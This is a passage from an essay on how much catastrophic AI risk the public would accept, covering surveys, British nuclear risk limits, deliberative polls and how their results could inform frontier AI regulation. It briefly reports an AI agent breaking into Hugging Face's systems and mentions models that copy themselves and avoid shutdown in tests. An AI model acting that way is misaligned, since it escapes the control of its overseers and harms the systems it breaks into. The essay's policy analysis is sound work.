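The first row is a mistake. The others are useful for different purposes. Deaths per year helps a government compare two industries, although a bigger industry can look more dangerous on this measure without being any less careful. Risk per person helps someone decide whether to fly, but nobody can make that choice about an AI catastrophe. AI comes out worse in every row, so Noetel's broader point holds if the forecasts are roughly right. However, 4,000 is one of several figures the same forecasts would support.

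The 94% were also probably not asking for a particular death rate. Holding AI to aviation's 150 deaths a year would require keeping the chance of catastrophe by 2100 below about 1 in 73,000, and a 1% chance is more than 700 times that. If everyone answered both questions, and half would take the bargain with the 1% risk, at least 44% of the sample (94 + 50 − 100) wanted airline-level safety and also accepted a risk far above it.

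Those people may not have been confused. Most of us associate airline safety with certified aircraft, trained pilots and crash investigators, not with a number of deaths. The 94% figure is good evidence that Australians want AI to be tested and inspected as thoroughly as aircraft, but weak evidence of how much remaining risk they would accept.

### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

Researchers asked how much technological risk the public would accept long before anyone worried about frontier AI models. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace today's risk thresholds to the first Cold War risk analyses, such as those for nuclear systems. They point out that governments have not agreed on equivalent thresholds for AI, and that setting them requires democratic deliberation.

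One way to estimate how much risk people will accept is to look at what they do. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with their benefits. Starr assumed that society had reached a tolerable balance for familiar technologies through trial and error. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from things they chose to do, such as skiing, as from things imposed on them, such as electricity generation. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed" and preferences people report when asked "stated".

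Wages are another source of revealed preferences. Suppose that workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000 in pay. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $10 million for one expected death. At that rate, the compensation for a 1 in 500 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be $20,000, or about $270 a year. Many people would accept that much risk for that much pay in a job, but half of the Australians turned down a smaller risk in return for 20 years of life.

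The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the worker chose the job and can leave it. By contrast, nobody can escape catastrophic AI risk by giving up chatbots, so people who use them every day aren't showing that they accept the risk. Revealed preferences are therefore a poor guide to how much of this risk people will accept. Prices also reflect only the dangers that buyers know about.

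### Asking people how safe is safe enough

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and other colleagues tried the other method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They doubted that past behaviour showed what people really wanted, because people may have had little information and few alternatives. So they asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, and their spouses to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power.

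Participants rated either the risks or the benefits of each item. They then said whether the item's risk was acceptable, and if not, how many times safer it should be. The instructions defined the acceptable level as the point at which more safety would no longer be worth what people had to give up for it, not as zero risk. Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, including whether people took it voluntarily, how well they understood it, how new it was and how much they dreaded it.

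Participants thought most existing risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's idea that society had already settled on tolerable levels. How risky they thought an activity was had little connection to how beneficial they thought it was. But when they adjusted the risks to acceptable levels, they allowed more risk for more beneficial activities. They also set stricter standards for risks that were involuntary, unfamiliar or poorly understood.

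The nine characteristics mostly reduced to two underlying ones. The first was how new, unknown and involuntary a risk was, and the second was how deadly and dreaded it was. Nuclear power was rated at or near the extreme on almost every characteristic that made people demand more safety. An AI catastrophe would probably be rated similarly, since the danger is new, experts disagree about it, few people have consented to it and it could kill hundreds of millions at once. These results suggest that people would demand more safety from AI than from an equally deadly but familiar technology, however likely they think a catastrophe is.

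The study was small, and its participants were unusually active citizens from one American town. But its instructions have an advantage over the Australian aviation question because they mentioned that safety involves trade-offs. People have hardly any reason to say no when asked whether AI should be as safe as flying if the question mentions no trade-offs.

### How Britain set its limits

Britain put numbers on tolerable risk after a dispute about a nuclear power station. From 1983 to 1985, a public inquiry under Sir Frank Layfield examined whether to build the Sizewell B reactor on the Suffolk coast. His 1987 report backed the reactor, but he also thought that public opinion should underlie judgements about risk, and that people had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety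 regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988, invited comments and revised it in 1992. The document set the upper limit of tolerable risk for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year from any large industrial plant. That was about the average person's chance of dying in a road accident at the time, so the HSE was relying partly on revealed preference. It regarded a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable.

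Between those limits, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as is reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. The HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of a benefit and trust that someone is controlling it and will keep trying to reduce it.

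These limits apply to the risk each individual faces, so a plant could meet them and still be capable of killing a whole town at once. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the HSE proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. It based this figure on the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate at Canvey Island on the Thames, where many people lived close to refineries and fuel stores.

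### The same forecast against two limits

To apply the limits to AI, a forecast for 2100 has to become a yearly risk. If the chance of catastrophe is the same every year and adds up to 2% over 75 years, the yearly chance is:

1 − 0.98<sup>1/75</sup> ≈ 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,700.

If the catastrophe kills one person in ten, each person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 37,000 a year. The next table shows the same calculation for 1% and 10%. The 10% figure is the panel experts' median if AI progress is rapid.

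| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Chance per year | One person's chance of death per year | Individual limit, 1 in 10,000 | Accident limit, 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 75,000 | Within | Within |
| 2% | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 37,000 | Within | Exceeds |
| 10% | 1 in 710 | 1 in 7,100 | Exceeds | Exceeds |

A 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is within the limit for individuals but above the limit for accidents. The individual limit would allow a chance of up to about 7%, which few people would call safe. It is that high because it doesn't depend on how many people are exposed. The limit gives the same result for a chemical works that exposes one neighbour to a 1 in 37,000 yearly risk of death and for a technology that exposes 8.2 billion people to that risk. Among Britain's 69 million people, that risk means about 1,900 expected deaths a year, somewhat more than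 now die on British roads.

The accident limit varies with the number of deaths only up to 50. It is the same for 820 million deaths as for 50, which is why even a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100 falls within it. Some safety analysts therefore lower the permitted frequency as the death toll rises. If the frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 820 million would be 1 in 82 billion a year. No test could show that a company had met such a standard, and applying it would ban every technology with an arguable chance of causing a catastrophe. Some people may favour such a ban after careful thought, but extrapolating from a limit based on Canvey Island gives little support for it.

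The verdict also depends on what counts as one plant, because the HSE wrote its limits for single sites. If 20 AI companies shared the 2% risk equally, each would have a 1 in 74,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Each company would then meet the accident limit, even though the 20 together exceed it. A regulator would first have to decide whether to judge a model, a company or the whole industry.

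Another approach compares the new risk with the one people already face, as the HSE did with road deaths. In a scenario where AI advances rapidly, experts attribute about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to it, according to Forecasting Research. Their median estimate of the risk from AI in that scenario is 10%, which implies a total of roughly 15%, with about 5% from other sources such as nuclear war and natural pandemics. AI would then roughly triple the danger. This comparison makes the risk look large without requiring a decision about how many deaths are too many. However, the same risk would look smaller in a more dangerous world, and that is a poor reason to accept it.

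No single measure is correct. The individual limit suits someone asking how AI changes their own prospects, and the accident limit suits a government that has to keep a society going. The public can help choose between them, but people can't do that in a survey that asks only for an acceptable percentage.

### Officials who set their own limit

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 people with national security experience, including former under secretaries and retired generals. The survey defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills at least 10 million people, about an eightieth of the toll used here. Four in ten respondents saw at least a 5% chance of one by 2050. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 61% put the chance of a catastrophe at or above the highest chance at which they would still push to maintain US leadership in AI.

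This design improves on most polls because each respondent gives both an estimate of the risk and a limit on the risk they would accept. Asking whether people are "worried" combines the two. The questions also include something that might have to be given up for safety, and the respondents had spent their careers caring about it.

The 61% covers only people who answered both questions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. It also includes anyone whose estimate of the risk exactly equalled the limit they would accept, which is likely to be common when people answer in round numbers. Someone who puts both at 1% is therefore in the same group as someone who sees a 30% risk and would tolerate 1%. People's estimates can exceed their limits because they are pessimistic about AI or because they are strict about risk, so a government can't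 tell from the total whether better evidence of safety would change any minds.

The sample was not random either, and the survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI. The timing may also have swayed answers in both directions. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead researcher as saying that fieldwork began just after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, so respondents had seen evidence of what the models could do. Fieldwork ended in July, just before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, so they had not yet seen that evidence of a model getting out of control.

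### Costs, rivals and discussion

Most Americans still favor caution when told in general terms that it could slow AI development. In September 2026, 86% told a Quinnipiac University poll that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and only 9% disagreed. But slower development is easy to accept when nobody says what will arrive late. A more specific question would say that a treatment for a common cancer might come in 2046 instead of 2036, and pollsters would ask it of people with and without the disease.

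Support for caution falls more visibly when people consider rival countries. In Politico's poll that month, 48% wanted to pause development because AI is already "good enough", and 31% wanted to continue for the benefits, according to The Express Tribune. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) reports that 43% of the same respondents found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. The cautious side's advantage shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still more than chance would normally produce with 2,064 respondents. The questions differed in other ways, so rivalry may not explain the whole change.

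Which cautious answer people choose also depends on which ones a poll offers. When Quinnipiac offered four positions on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Some of the 48% who chose a pause in Politico's poll might well have chosen a slowdown if that had been an option. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

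A delay also achieves less if a rival carries on. The Australians considered a delay that cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. If only some countries stopped, the risk might fall to 4%. By the earlier calculation, that would save about 8 million expected lives, fewer than the 11 million that might be lost because of a ten-year delay. Support for the delay in the survey is therefore weak evidence that people would support acting alone, but it could be good evidence that they would support an international agreement, provided they believed that the other countries would keep it.

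Nobody has tested whether these answers would change after discussion. At earlier events on AI, people became either more or less alarmed depending on what they heard, so it is hard to predict which way the answers would shift. Researchers could easily put the Australian trade-offs to a deliberative poll.

Such a poll should also vary the risk, as the asteroid forums did, but go well below 1%. If fewer people refused as the risk fell, the answers would begin to show how much risk people will tolerate, which a regulator could use. If half refused at every level, they might be reading every small number as "a small chance", as people did with the chemical plants. They might also think no company has the right to take such a risk with other people's lives, in which case making the model safer would not change their minds. Organisers would have to ask people for their reasons to find out which.

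## Can such processes legitimately inform frontier model policy?

Suppose a well-run deliberative poll found that most people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe this century but would refuse a 1 in 100 chance. A government could ignore the result, treat it as advice or turn it into a legal limit. Its choice should depend on how legitimate the process is. A process is legitimate if the people who have to live with its outcome have good reason to accept that outcome even when they dislike it. Philosophers argue about when people have such a reason, and political scientists test whether people accept such outcomes in practice.

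### Why the public might be owed a say

The simplest argument is that people should have some say in risks that others impose on their lives. Landemore applies this to AI, arguing that more people should be heard before consequential decisions, whether the danger is losing control of AI or losing national sovereignty to whoever controls it. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers issued a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare for much more powerful AI. Landemore objects that the statement mentioned society only as a beneficiary of this work, with no part in doing it.

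*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) makes the related argument that the most influential ideas in the study of human extinction come from an unrepresentative minority. Many of the field's best-known texts assume that technologically enhanced successors could live better lives than ours, that we should maximise total well-being, and that the far future can outweigh the present. By one influential definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, though plenty of people would call it a success. So an expert who briefs an assembly on "existential risk" may introduce a moral view that its members don't share, even before discussing probabilities.

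Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view can still be correct. They ask only that experts learn the public's moral intuitions and have strong arguments before dismissing them.

Everyone can have a say in the risks they face, but not a veto, because nobody could run an airline or a chemical plant if any one of 8.2 billion people could block whatever put them at risk. Giving everyone a say therefore requires a way to combine many views into one recommendation. Elections do this badly for AI because voters choose between parties on many issues at once, and only 6% of the US voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues.

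Fishkin argues that a random sample can stand in for the rest of the public. If the members' opinions match the public's when they arrive, their opinions when they leave should show what the public would think with the same information and time for discussion. Lafont (2017) sets out this reasoning in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* before criticising it.

The poll shows what the public would think after one particular briefing. This limitation matters more for AI than for most subjects, since newcomers' views moved in opposite directions at the Harvard lecture and Meta's forum. A single event therefore can't establish what an informed public would think about catastrophic risk.

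### Deferring to strangers

The philosopher Cristina Lafont opposes letting mini-publics make decisions that voters never get to ratify. Supporters say that discussion improves the members' judgement and that the members resemble the population, but Lafont argues that neither claim justifies giving mini-publics that power. If good judgement is what matters, there is no reason to insist on a random sample, because a panel of specialists might do better. The same reasoning would count against elections, in which people vote without any briefing.

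If a panel's legitimacy depends on its members resembling the public, they lose that resemblance when they change their minds. People who did not take part would have to obey conclusions that most of the public may not share, reached by strangers nobody can vote out.

*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020), a later reply to critics, calls such deference "blind" when people have no reason to expect that others will decide as they themselves would after considering the relevant information. Ignorance of the subject does not by itself make deference blind. A passenger who knows nothing about engines can sensibly defer to an engineer, since both want the plane to stay in the air. Similarly, people can let specialists judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But they have no reason to expect that a group of strangers will accept the same level of risk on their behalf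 as they would themselves.

One reply is that mini-publics can advise without deciding. Lafont supports such uses, in which a mini-public's reasons feed into wider public debate. Her objection therefore doesn't count against using a deliberative poll to *inform* policy, but it would apply if officials adopted every recommendation automatically or a company cited the poll to end the debate.

Deliberative polls can also give the public better grounds for deferring to their members, because organisers know what each member thought at the start. Someone at home might oppose any new rules for AI companies. If 40 members arrived with the same view and 34 left in favour of compulsory outside testing, this person has some reason to think the same arguments would have persuaded them too. If only 21 of the 40 had changed their minds, this person couldn't tell whether they would have done the same.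 An assembly that publishes only a joint text can't provide this evidence.

Supporters can add that people already defer to AI companies, and to an intelligence agency that applies a classified threshold. People have even less reason to expect the decisions these bodies make to match their own. This is a good argument for consulting a mini-public, but not for giving it the final word.

### Difficulty, delay and secrecy

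Citizens don't have to master the technical details of frontier AI to judge what risk is worth taking. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites research showing that citizens are willing and able to deliberate on complex policy. There is more reason to doubt their judgement of very small risks. People in the insurance experiments offered the same premium at 1 in 100,000 and at 1 in 10 million, so a panel's choice between two limits in that range would mean little. Organisers should use probabilities that members can tell apart.

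An assembly also takes months to arrange, so it couldn't judge a new model during the early access that the June 2026 executive order gives officials, which lasts at most 30 days. But it could set a limit that covers every model for several years, and meet again early if the evidence changes substantially. It wouldn't need to judge each model, just as a legislature doesn't need to vote on each aircraft.

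Some of the evidence is secret or dangerous to share. A test report might explain how a model found a flaw in a power grid, and Xiyue warns that sharing such details with an assembly could create new risks. Members would usually need only the testers' conclusion. US courts can already show a jury an unclassified summary of secret evidence, after a judge has checked that it is fair. An AI assembly would need a similar check, because whoever writes the summary could easily mislead the members. A few members with security clearance could compare the summary with the original and tell the others whether it leaves out anything important.

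### Who pays, and who is missing

AI companies have paid for or backed several of the largest exercises on AI, and they have an interest in the answers. They also have the money, data and power to act on what people say, so excluding them could leave an assembly with no influence. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to pay into a common fund while an independent body chooses the question, witnesses and members, and publishes the result whatever it is. Participants should also be free to tell the sponsor to stop. The 2023 exercise with OpenAI did not meet this standard, because its organisers removed the statement opposing AI altogether.

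An American decision to train a dangerous model would expose everyone to the risk, but Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population. Political theorists disagree about whether a decision has to involve everyone it affects or only those who must obey it. If it has to involve everyone affected, a US panel on catastrophic risk leaves out nearly everyone who should be there. Lafont asks why a mini-public chosen for the quality of its decisions should exclude foreigners, and although she means this as a challenge to her opponents, including foreigners would make good sense here.

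National governments are already making these decisions, and consulting their own citizens is better than consulting nobody. A national panel also has a stronger claim to set a strict limit than a loose one, because a loose limit exposes people abroad to a risk they weren't asked about. But a strict limit may also harm people abroad by holding back a more capable model that could help cure their diseases.

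### Dividing the work

Xiyue's division of tasks avoids some of these problems. Citizens would set values and limits in advance, leaving technical incidents to specialists and emergencies to officials. Citizens would also review afterwards whether the institutions had acted as they should.

The division works fairly well for an incident like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Engineers would work out how the agent got in. Officials could order the company to shut the agent down, if an assembly had already approved that kind of power. Months later, another assembly could question the company and the officials and judge, without reading any code, what they knew, when they acted and whether they kept to the rules.

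Other cases are harder. Officials who want more freedom have a reason to declare an emergency, so the rules should state who can declare one and when it ends. The specialists who understand an incident best may work for the company that caused it. A review can improve conduct after a near miss, but after a catastrophe it would come too late for hundreds of millions of people.

The most serious difficulty is that citizens can't set a limit and leave the rest to experts if the experts disagree about whether a model meets it. Suppose an assembly decides that a new generation of models must have no more than a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. One well-qualified expert puts the chance at 0.02% and another puts it at 2%. Whether the models meet the limit then depends on how officials combine the two estimates.

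| What officials use | Estimate | Within the 0.5% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The lower estimate | 0.02% | Yes |
| The geometric mean | 0.2% | Yes |
| The arithmetic mean | 1.01% | No |
| The higher estimate | 2% | No |

The arithmetic mean is the right figure if each expert is equally likely to be correct. More generally, if *w* is the chance that the pessimist is correct, the models meet the limit only if:

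2*w* + 0.02(1 − *w*) ≤ 0.5, which means *w* ≤ 0.24.

So the decision depends on whether the pessimist has more than about a one in four chance of being right. No forecasting record can settle that for catastrophic AI risk, and an official who settles it privately has more influence over the outcome than the assembly that chose the 0.5%.

Members could reduce that influence by deciding in advance what should happen when experts disagree. They might put the burden of proof on the company, for example, so that it could proceed only if sceptical outside testers agreed that the risk was below the limit. Experts who disagree about the chance of catastrophe may still agree about what happened in a laboratory, so members could also base limits on behaviour that testers can observe, such as a rule against releasing any model that copies itself and avoids shutdown in a test.

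Specialists would still have to choose the tests and the pass marks, and a lenient pass mark accepts more risk. Members would therefore need to meet the specialists again once the tests were drafted, and ask what dangers the tests might miss.

### Do people accept a decision more readily?

Several experiments have tested whether a mini-public makes other people more willing to accept a decision. Between December 2020 and January 2021, Germann and colleagues asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week. They asked everyone to imagine that the decision had gone against them. Some participants read that a citizens' assembly had considered the question first. The researchers also varied whether the assembly's advice was followed, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision. They had registered the design and analysis before collecting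 data.

Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the result, both on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how much each feature changed the ratings.

| Feature of the decision | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly whose advice prevailed, compared with no assembly | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly whose advice lost, compared with no assembly | +0.45 | +0.14 |
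| A referendum, compared with a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The 0.14 could easily be due to chance. An assembly therefore made people more willing to accept an unwelcome decision only if its advice prevailed, though they thought the process somewhat fairer either way. The gains were mainly among people with little trust in politicians. The referendum had a larger effect than the assembly, which supports Lafont's view that people want a say of their own.

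Every participant in the experiment got a result they opposed, so the assembly must have disagreed with them when parliament followed its advice and agreed with them when parliament rejected it. Some people may have accepted the result because fellow citizens had studied the question and reached the opposite view, rather than because parliament had listened to those citizens. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

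*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) found that ignoring a mini-public can lower public support for a decision. The 3,102 Belgian participants read about a government decision on how to spend €10 million on transport, and some of them read that 50 randomly selected citizens had recommended two measures. Compared with a decision made without a panel, adopting both recommendations raised perceived fairness by 0.64 points and willingness to accept the decision by 0.45 points on seven-point scales. Adopting neither lowered fairness by 0.64 points and acceptance by 0.53. Adopting only one also seemed to lower support slightly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on how support was measured.

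The Irish experiment found no such harm, perhaps because all its participants had read that the government could consult an assembly, so those whose story had no assembly may have minded that none was held. Participants who read that their assembly's recommendation was not followed had also just learned that a group of informed citizens agreed with them.

Governments often adopt only part of what a mini-public recommends. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite a count of 55 cases by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). About four in ten mini-publics saw all their recommendations implemented, five in ten saw some implemented and one in ten saw none. If the Belgian results held everywhere, the average effect on acceptance would be between:

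0.4 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.53 ≈ +0.05

and, using the larger loss for partial adoption:

0.4 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.32 − 0.1 × 0.53 ≈ −0.03.

Both figures are close to zero. The calculation extrapolates a long way from one experiment about Belgian transport, but it suggests that a government shouldn't hold an assembly on AI just to make its policy more popular.

A mini-public may help even less in an emergency. *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic* (Muradova and Suiter, 2022) reports an experiment from April 2020 in which 2,088 people in the United States and Britain read a news item about a longer COVID-19 lockdown. In one version, the government was following the advice of 1,000 randomly chosen citizens who had met online for five days. Readers of that version rated their willingness to comply at 8.56 out of 10, compared with 8.76 for those who read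 only about the extension. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Among people with the least trust in citizens' assemblies, willingness to comply was lower with the assembly, at 7.09 compared with 7.91 without it. Among those with the most trust, it was slightly higher with the assembly, at 9.61 compared with 9.36. Most people were already very willing to comply, which left little room for an increase, and what they said may differ from what they did. The result still gives some support to Xiyue's idea of leaving emergencies to officials.

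A lockdown works only if millions of people obey it, while a limit on frontier models would mainly bind a few companies. Public acceptance would instead matter by helping the limit survive the next election or a lobbying campaign, an effect that none of these experiments tested.

They also measured whether a process seemed legitimate to participants. Participants read a few sentences about an assembly and could not check who had chosen its witnesses, so they would have rated a rigged assembly with the same description just as highly.

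### What happened to other recommendations

France's climate convention shows the danger of promising too much. President Emmanuel Macron said he would pass on its proposals "without filter". According to figures that Germann and colleagues cite, the government rejected 53% of them and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%, leaving about 10% intact. In *Mini-publics and the public* (Castell and Elstub, 2024), the political scientist Stephen Elstub suggests that the convention may have done Macron more harm than good, which would fit the Belgian experiment.

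Climate Assembly UK had the opposite problem, because few people knew it existed. Civil servants told Elstub's research team that they would not act on the assembly's recommendations because ignoring them was too easy, and that they would have felt more obliged to consider them if there had been more public pressure. Journalists told the team that they hadn't reported more on a similar assembly in Scotland because it had to make a difference before it was news. An assembly can therefore remain without publicity or influence because each depends on the other.

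Irish assemblies have done better. They helped bring about same-sex marriage and legal abortion, and about two thirds of Irish voters had heard of the assembly that considered abortion. Voters decided both issues in referendums, which partly answers Lafont's objection. But Irish politicians have not acted on some other proposals, including one for fixed parliamentary terms.

OpenAI promised less than Macron did. Before the 2023 ranking exercise, it agreed only to join a discussion and respond to the results. The Collective Intelligence Project then made six recommendations, including that companies monitor their models' effects after release, show that they enforce their usage rules, and share data on how people use the models. In a two-paragraph published reply, OpenAI mostly listed work it was already doing and said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the report.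 It set no deadlines and didn't say how it would show that it was enforcing its rules.

OpenAI kept its promise, but the promise was too weak to matter much. Landemore advised the programme, which funded ten teams that year, and says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could have supported. A better promise would commit the sponsor to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejected.

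### Where a result could enter a decision

A public judgement about acceptable risk would fill a gap in AI companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined the published policies of twelve companies, and all scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many of the policies use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them.

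The risk-management method behind those scores starts with the highest risk a company will accept. The company then chooses warning signs, such as a test score that suggests a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and decides how well its safeguards must work once those signs appear. If the safeguards fall short, the company pauses. A citizens' assembly could supply the risk tolerance, and specialists could work out the test scores and safeguards that follow from it. A fixed public limit would also make it easier to notice if companies that measure themselves against competitors relaxed their standards together.

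The law gives these policies some force. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish them and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a policy that meets certain standards. An assembly could advise California or the AI Office on how much risk is acceptable. But a company that must obey its own policy has a reason to keep it vague, so a regulator would probably have to impose the limit.

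US federal law has no such limit yet. As of early December 2026, none of the three proposals in Congress for a regulator that could block dangerous models had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would place that regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

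A regulator with the power to block a model has to decide how much risk is too much, and a deliberative poll could help. Congress could require the regulator to commission one before setting its first risk limit, and to explain publicly any departure from the result. Britain's safety regulator did something similar on a smaller scale when it published its limits for nuclear risk and invited comments.

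The June 2026 executive order offers less opportunity for public input, because officials apply its threshold in secret. They could still ask the public what risk it would accept, but nobody outside the government could tell whether the answer made any difference.

### Choosing a design

Landemore proposes starting quickly and improving the process over time. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. Within months, this would produce a draft statement of principles, with separate results for each region where views differ. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. If time allowed, local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would approve, amend or replace the text.

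Earlier projects suggest that the first two steps are technically possible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries for online discussions about bullying in virtual reality.

But a consultation through chatbots would miss people who don't use them. Landemore accepts that this would limit its legitimacy, and notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them. That comparison is less reassuring for catastrophic risk, because later amendments can't undo a catastrophe that happened while the first draft was in force. Early drafts should therefore err on the side of caution.

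The models that summarise people's answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's. Several models could check one another's summaries, but a few companies would still control them all.

The final text would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners often cite. That might be enough for broad principles. But a limit on the risk from a new model needs an authority that can stop the company, and no global authority can do that. In 2024, campaigners set out options for global deliberation, ranging from a single global assembly to a series of linked local dialogues. Local and national events have the advantage of reporting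 to governments that can act, and organisers could make the answers comparable by asking the same questions everywhere.

The Odyssean process, which the Odyssean Institute designed for catastrophic and other complex risks, puts more emphasis on uncertainty. Experts look for emerging dangers and estimate how they might develop. About 100 citizens discuss their values and possible solutions. They don't see the experts' findings at first, so that the findings don't shape what they think matters. Analysts then look for policies that would work tolerably well whichever expert turned out to be right.

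One way to do this is to compare the regret of each choice, meaning how many more expected deaths it causes than the best choice available in the same circumstances. The two experts mentioned earlier put the risk at 0.02% and 2%. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill 820 million people, that a year of testing would remove three quarters of the risk but cause 1.1 million deaths by delaying medical progress, and that never releasing the model would lead to 27.5 million deaths over 25 years.

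| Choice | Expected deaths if the risk is 0.02% | Expected deaths if the risk is 2% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.2 million | 16.4 million | 11.2 million |
| Test for a year, then release | 1.1 million | 5.2 million | 1.0 million |
| Never release | 27.5 million | 27.5 million | 27.3 million |

Testing first is never much worse than the best choice, so people could support it without deciding which expert to believe. It is also the best choice if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, although never releasing the model would then be better than releasing it now. The result could change if testing removed less of the risk or if people gave weight to future generations. Assembly members could decide which losses to count and ask the analysts to rerun the comparison.

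This is the most promising of the designs for dealing with a hundredfold disagreement, but it gives the analysts a lot of power. Few members could check a complicated model of the future, and a mistake or hidden assumption could determine the recommendation. Organisers could hire two or more teams with different views to build separate models. If the teams recommended different policies, members could ask them to find the assumption that caused the difference.
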